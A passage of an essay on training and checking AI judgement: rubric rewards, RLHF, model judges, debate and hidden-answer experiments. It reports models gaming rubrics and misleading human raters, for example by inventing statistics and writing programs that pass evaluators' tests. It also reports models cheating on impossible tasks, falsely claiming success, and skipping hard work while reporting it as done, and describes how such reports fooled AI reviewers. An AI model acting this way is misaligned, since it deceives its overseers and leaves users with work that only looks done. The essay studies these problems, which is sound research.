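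Coupling between variables does multiply the number of rules. Six variables, each divided into ten intervals, require a million rules, and twenty variables require more than anyone could write. This is a problem of quantity, though Cheng says it is not. People can sometimes avoid needing so many rules by finding a better form of description. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, fits on one line even though every planet's path depends on all the others.

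Even if no rulebook can be complete, a partial one may still be valuable, as Goldberg's formulas for clinicians' judgements were. It can also teach, because learners supply much of what it leaves out. Eight short instructions helped Cho and colleagues' novices because they already knew how to talk to a child. But stating a method doesn't guarantee that people can carry it out, as the coaching of the debaters showed.

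A more modest version of Cheng's view is easier to defend. He cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for some inputs. By the same reasoning, a written account of a complicated skill will have exceptions. A sensible human learner may notice when the account stops making sense, but a model trained to satisfy the account has no training incentive to depart from it in those cases.

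### Rubrics as written-down judgement

Developers now train models on written accounts of good judgement called rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a particular request, each with a weight. In training, a model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights

Criteria for faults have negative weights, and any result below 0 counts as 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a question with one checkable answer amounts to a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics therefore extend training on outcomes to tasks such as medical advice, where no single test settles whether an answer is good.

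Writing good criteria takes expertise. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which uses 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per request, cites a finding that rubrics written by people were about 27 percentage points more accurate than rubrics written by models. Cho and colleagues' result is in some tension with this, because a model wrote their best guide. However, that model had read hundreds of expert replies, and the guide it wrote without them did no better than the experts' framework.

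Even when a rubric's criteria are good, adding up their weights can produce misleading scores. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 4 points for advising emergency care and 2 points for each of three possible causes. An answer that advises emergency care and names one cause earns 6 points out of 10, the same as an answer that names all three causes but never mentions emergency care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can learn in training to make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them would prevent some of this.

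Criteria that nobody wrote down are a harder problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. With a weak judge, much of the apparent progress was false. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met at the start of the medical training, and 65 per cent by the end. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

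A better judge did not solve the problem of qualities missing from the rubric. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models that graded overall quality without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The gains were largest on criteria that required particular content, and a model can meet more of those by writing more. Training may therefore make an omitted quality worse instead of leaving it unchanged. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational, but the persuasive models also became less accurate when their training rewarded only listeners' reactions.

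Models can be trained with preference scores, which need no list of criteria, or with checklists, which state the criteria explicitly. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches. The researchers turned each instruction into a checklist, had AI judges and small programs check every item, and used the combined score to train a model with 7 billion weights. This was the only method they compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test how well a model follows instructions. Checklists should do best on this kind of task, since the user has already stated most of what a good answer needs.

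Legal work is harder to itemise. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them against expert-written rubrics and by choosing the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The rankings from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring.

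The gap between individual judgements was much smaller. A single choice matched the intended order about 67 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for rubric scores, and combining about 50 choices per task magnified this advantage. The intended order came from the prompts, so the lawyers may have noticed differences in style that the rubrics were not meant to measure. The study compared two ways of assessing answers and did not train a model on either. Even so, it suggests that the lawyers recognised qualities that the rubric writers had not managed to list.

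The two results are consistent if checklists work best where people can say in advance what they want. For judgement of the legal kind, Yang and colleagues note that some researchers now derive rubrics from people's choices, so that experts only have to choose and a model puts the criteria into words. In TASTE, however, models drew crude rules from examples, which is a reason for caution about this approach. A derived rubric would have to predict experts' choices between new answers before anyone could trust it as a description of their judgement.

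## Checking judgement when there is no answer key

Rubrics let developers train a model on tasks that no single test can settle, but somebody still has to decide whether an answer is good. Without a ground truth, that usually comes down to whether a rater accepts it. The share of answers that raters accept depends on three quantities:

approval = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *r* is the share of right answers that raters accept, and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they accept.

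Suppose a model is right half the time, and its raters accept 60 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, so they approve half its answers overall. Approval would rise to 60 per cent if the model learned to be right every time, or if it learned nothing about the subject but made its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and on a hard task the second may be much easier to learn. The worse raters are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less they reward accuracy. The listeners in the persuasion contest hardly noticed inaccurate claims, so they would have rewarded accuracy very little.

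### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for post-training on ratings. The researchers used two tasks with an answer key hidden from the evaluators.

In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

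For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on general chatbot ratings. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

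| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. On the reading task, the evaluators were only slightly better than chance before training, and in one version they became worse than chance. They kept trying throughout, using the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

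After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently, whereas before it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so students relied on running tests, which incorrect programs could now pass. In one example, the program written after training passed fewer of the official tests than the one written before (27 per cent against 58 per cent), but only the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

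When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true answers instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the training method was otherwise the same.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect came from faults in the set-up. During training, the reading model saw only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of these openings contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance of answering correctly and gained nothing from doing so, but it could still learn to give convincing answers.

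Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70 per cent, while it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original set-up. They reran only the version with chatbot ratings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues reply that the restrictions imitate real raters, who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but not for hiding most of it from the model that had to answer. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary post-training, though it is more relevant to tasks with no answer key, where the model and its graders may both be unable to find the right answer. The programming result is more reliable, although the training software also cut off roughly a third of those task descriptions,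 and nobody has repeated the experiment without that fault.

Newer models also sometimes falsely claim success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent. The developers could count these cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible.

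For work without an answer key, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience of giving long, difficult projects to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts, then listed everything they had done as if the work were complete. The researcher's impression is that the appearance of outputs is improving faster than their quality, especially where they are hard to check. This is one person's account of unusually demanding use, but it fits what we would expect from training on approval.

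### Grading by another model

Developers often use another model to check the work, because it can read everything and run as many times as they like. Model judges do well when they have a correct answer to compare with, as in *Inside-Out*. They agree less with experts when judging quality, both for tutors' replies and for the research proposals in TASTE. The experts in TASTE also often disagreed with one another.

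Some faults of model judges are fairly easy to correct. A developer can offset the effect of order seen in TASTE, for example, by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A preference for long or confident answers is harder to remove, because length and confidence sometimes go with quality. Rewriting every answer to the same length and tone would help.

A defect is much harder to correct when the judge shares it with the model it grades. If a judge favoured proposals that closely answered their question, as the models in TASTE did, a model trained on the judge's grades would learn to write such proposals, and its grades would rise steadily.

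More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20 per cent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.8 per cent of these flaws (0.2³). But if half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 10 per cent, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 10 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to share many blind spots, since they have the same weights and training data. Human reviewers also share biases, but they come from different backgrounds.

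A misleading report can also fool model judges. The Redwood Research account describes AI reviewers that accepted claims of success from models that had cheated, occasionally even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' scores were a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. In simpler cases, reviewers gave reasonable assessments when told to ignore the write-up and inspect the work itself.

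Developers already rely on such judges for important decisions. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, describes the company's automated audits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model puts another into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the second model's behaviour. Newer Claude models did much better on these audits than those released six months earlier. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. The company has also used them to guide improvements to its models, so a fault the judge cannot detect could survive while the scores improve. Leike cites other evidence consistent with the audit results, including fixed tests and users' experience, which makes this less likely for faults that people would notice.

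### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to use models' persuasive skill to check their answers. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A judge who would not have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when the opponent points it out.

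Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with the same collection of reading passages that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could read the passage but the judges could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In Wen and colleagues' study, where only one model argued, persuasive skill made evaluators less accurate, so the benefit may depend on having an opponent.

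However, Khan and colleagues gave the judges a tool that marked which quotations really came from the passage. Debaters therefore could not gain much by inventing evidence, which was one of the main ways the unopposed model had misled people. The tool served as a small answer key, which judges would not have in a debate about which research project to fund. Earlier experiments with short debates had suggested that judges without full access to the text might gain nothing from the debates.

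These experiments counted a debater as lying if it defended the answer marked wrong in the key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one. They therefore measured what models believed before the debate, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer.

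They asked four models 300 questions, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main findings partly conflict:

- Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed.
- When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for each side without a debate, it rated those *against* the model's belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.
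- When each debater spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage, because it could answer the first and had the last word.
- Given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

The first result appears to support the assumption behind debate, and Carro and colleagues read it that way. But models from different companies often share moral views, so the judge may have favoured the side it already believed. GPT-5's ratings weaken the case further, since they suggest that the sincere arguments were not better. The experiment also can't show whether debate led to sounder verdicts, because there were no correct answers to check them against. The last finding is a problem for any system that lets debaters choose their side, because both may choose the side they expect the judge to favour.

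Debate may also help for reasons largely other than opposition. In one form, a critic attacks a proposed solution, a defender replies and a judge gives a score. Jacob Pfau, who researches such methods, compared two ways of using extra critics. One was to pick the critic that most lowered the judge's score, and the other was to average the scores over several ordinary critics. Almost all the benefit came from averaging, except in one setting with programming problems.

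Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving and Pfau, think existing forms of debate do not suit some of the hardest judgements. Debate works best when a claim rests on a chain of steps and showing that one step is false settles the debate. Whether a system is safe or a field is worth entering instead depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The judge would have to decide how relevant each piece is and how far they all depend on the same assumption. Ten studies that rely on one mistaken theory may count for little more than a single study, even if nobody could fault any of them individually.

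### Practice on questions with hidden answers

Some questions that call for judgement have an answer that the judge cannot yet see. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. One is tasks that specialists can grade easily but other people cannot, so the specialists' verdicts can serve as a hidden answer key. The other is research that people finished after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give a model the notes and code from the middle of a project and compare its next steps with what the team did and found.

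The studies of experiments and events have already shown that models can learn from questions like these. The difficulty is in moving to questions that never get an answer. For instance, a developer might want a model to design experiments that reveal whether an AI system is honest, and train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the model could predict their results perfectly and learn to design more poor tests. To find out whether the training had worked, someone would have to judge the new designs, which nobody could score in the first place.

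Other methods stretch the range of tasks that count as checkable. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train models on long mathematical proofs, which a program cannot simply compare with a correct answer. Their method treats the chain of thought as a hidden step between question and answer, and relies on the inequality

ln P(answer | question) ≥ average of ln P(answer | question, chain of thought)

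where the average is over the chains of thought the model might write. Training raises the right-hand side by favouring reasoning that makes a known good proof more probable. On proofs, this worked better than training only on the problems with checkable answers. But it still requires an expert to have written a good answer, so it replaces the automatic checker without replacing the expert.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

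Developers would need less of this if training on checkable tasks improved judgement generally. Bowkis and colleagues trace one version of this hope to a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It holds that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will produce skills that carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Models already write well, although no program can test whether prose is good.

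Writing is a weaker example than it seems, because readers recognise good prose and the model may have learned from their ratings directly. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* makes a similar point about feedback on drafts. It is hard to specify what makes a comment seem helpful but easy to see whether the writer likes it. But the writer may never find out whether the comment makes the finished piece better for its readers.

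Leike gives a more practical reason for optimism in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he claims that checking research is easier than producing it. But in *Alignment is not solved*, he admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning don't help. GPT-4.1's success at picking research ideas without written reasoning would fit that explanation.

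But he thinks automated research can make a lot of progress without good taste. Models could try many ideas, including dull ones, and people could sort through the results. Models could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times, or train on examples chosen to teach taste. He says that decisions that need taste take up only a small part of his team's time, and that researchers will be able to understand the work of a model that is no better than they are.

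Pfau replied that no one can inspect fuzzy judgement separately from the rest of research. A model writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which odd result to mention. Checking them all would take too long, and nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. He also argued that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, whereas one model doing most of a field's research would repeat the same mistakes everywhere.

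Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expects people to keep checking the important results for some time. He said that most of the small choices probably don't matter much, and that researchers can supply more examples of their own judgement. Pfau also worried that a model that has done far more research than any person may develop good taste that nobody else can follow. People would then have to let it choose the direction of research without understanding why, or give up much of the benefit.

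Leike is probably right that most small choices are harmless, but a reviewer may not be able to tell which ones are not. Choosing a dataset looks routine, yet poor choices determined the conclusions of the agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers. Repeating an experiment would not expose the mistake, because every repetition would use the same poor data. His proposals should work best where a bad choice eventually produces a visible failure, and worst where the only sign of success is that the work looks convincing.

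### Separating sound judgement from convincing output

An experiment could settle part of this dispute by measuring accuracy and approval separately. It would need difficult questions that the experimenters can answer but the raters cannot, such as questions about the results of recent unpublished projects. The experimenters would train three copies of the same model: one on raters' approval, one on the true answers to similar questions, and one only on easily checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming.

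Each copy would answer new questions to measure *a*, the share it gets right. It would then argue for answers that the experimenters had picked at random, half of them wrong. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of *r* and *w*, the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept, because a model's own mistakes tend to fall on the hardest questions, where raters are easiest to mislead. The test would distinguish the two imaginary models that both reached 60 per cent approval, since one would be right every time and the other only half the time.

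Raters should also see some of the arguments after an editor has cut them to the same length and put them in the same plain style. If a model's advantage disappears, it came from presentation. Skill has carried over from checkable tasks if the copy trained only on mathematics and programming gets more of the new questions right than the original model did, but not if raters accept more of its answers without more of them being right.

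Experimenters could use the same design to test the remedies, by adding a model judge or an opposing debater and seeing whether raters accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which one team has a model hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A checking method that failed these tests would be hard to trust on questions without known answers, and even one that passed might still fail there, because the questions people have managed to answer may be easier to judge.
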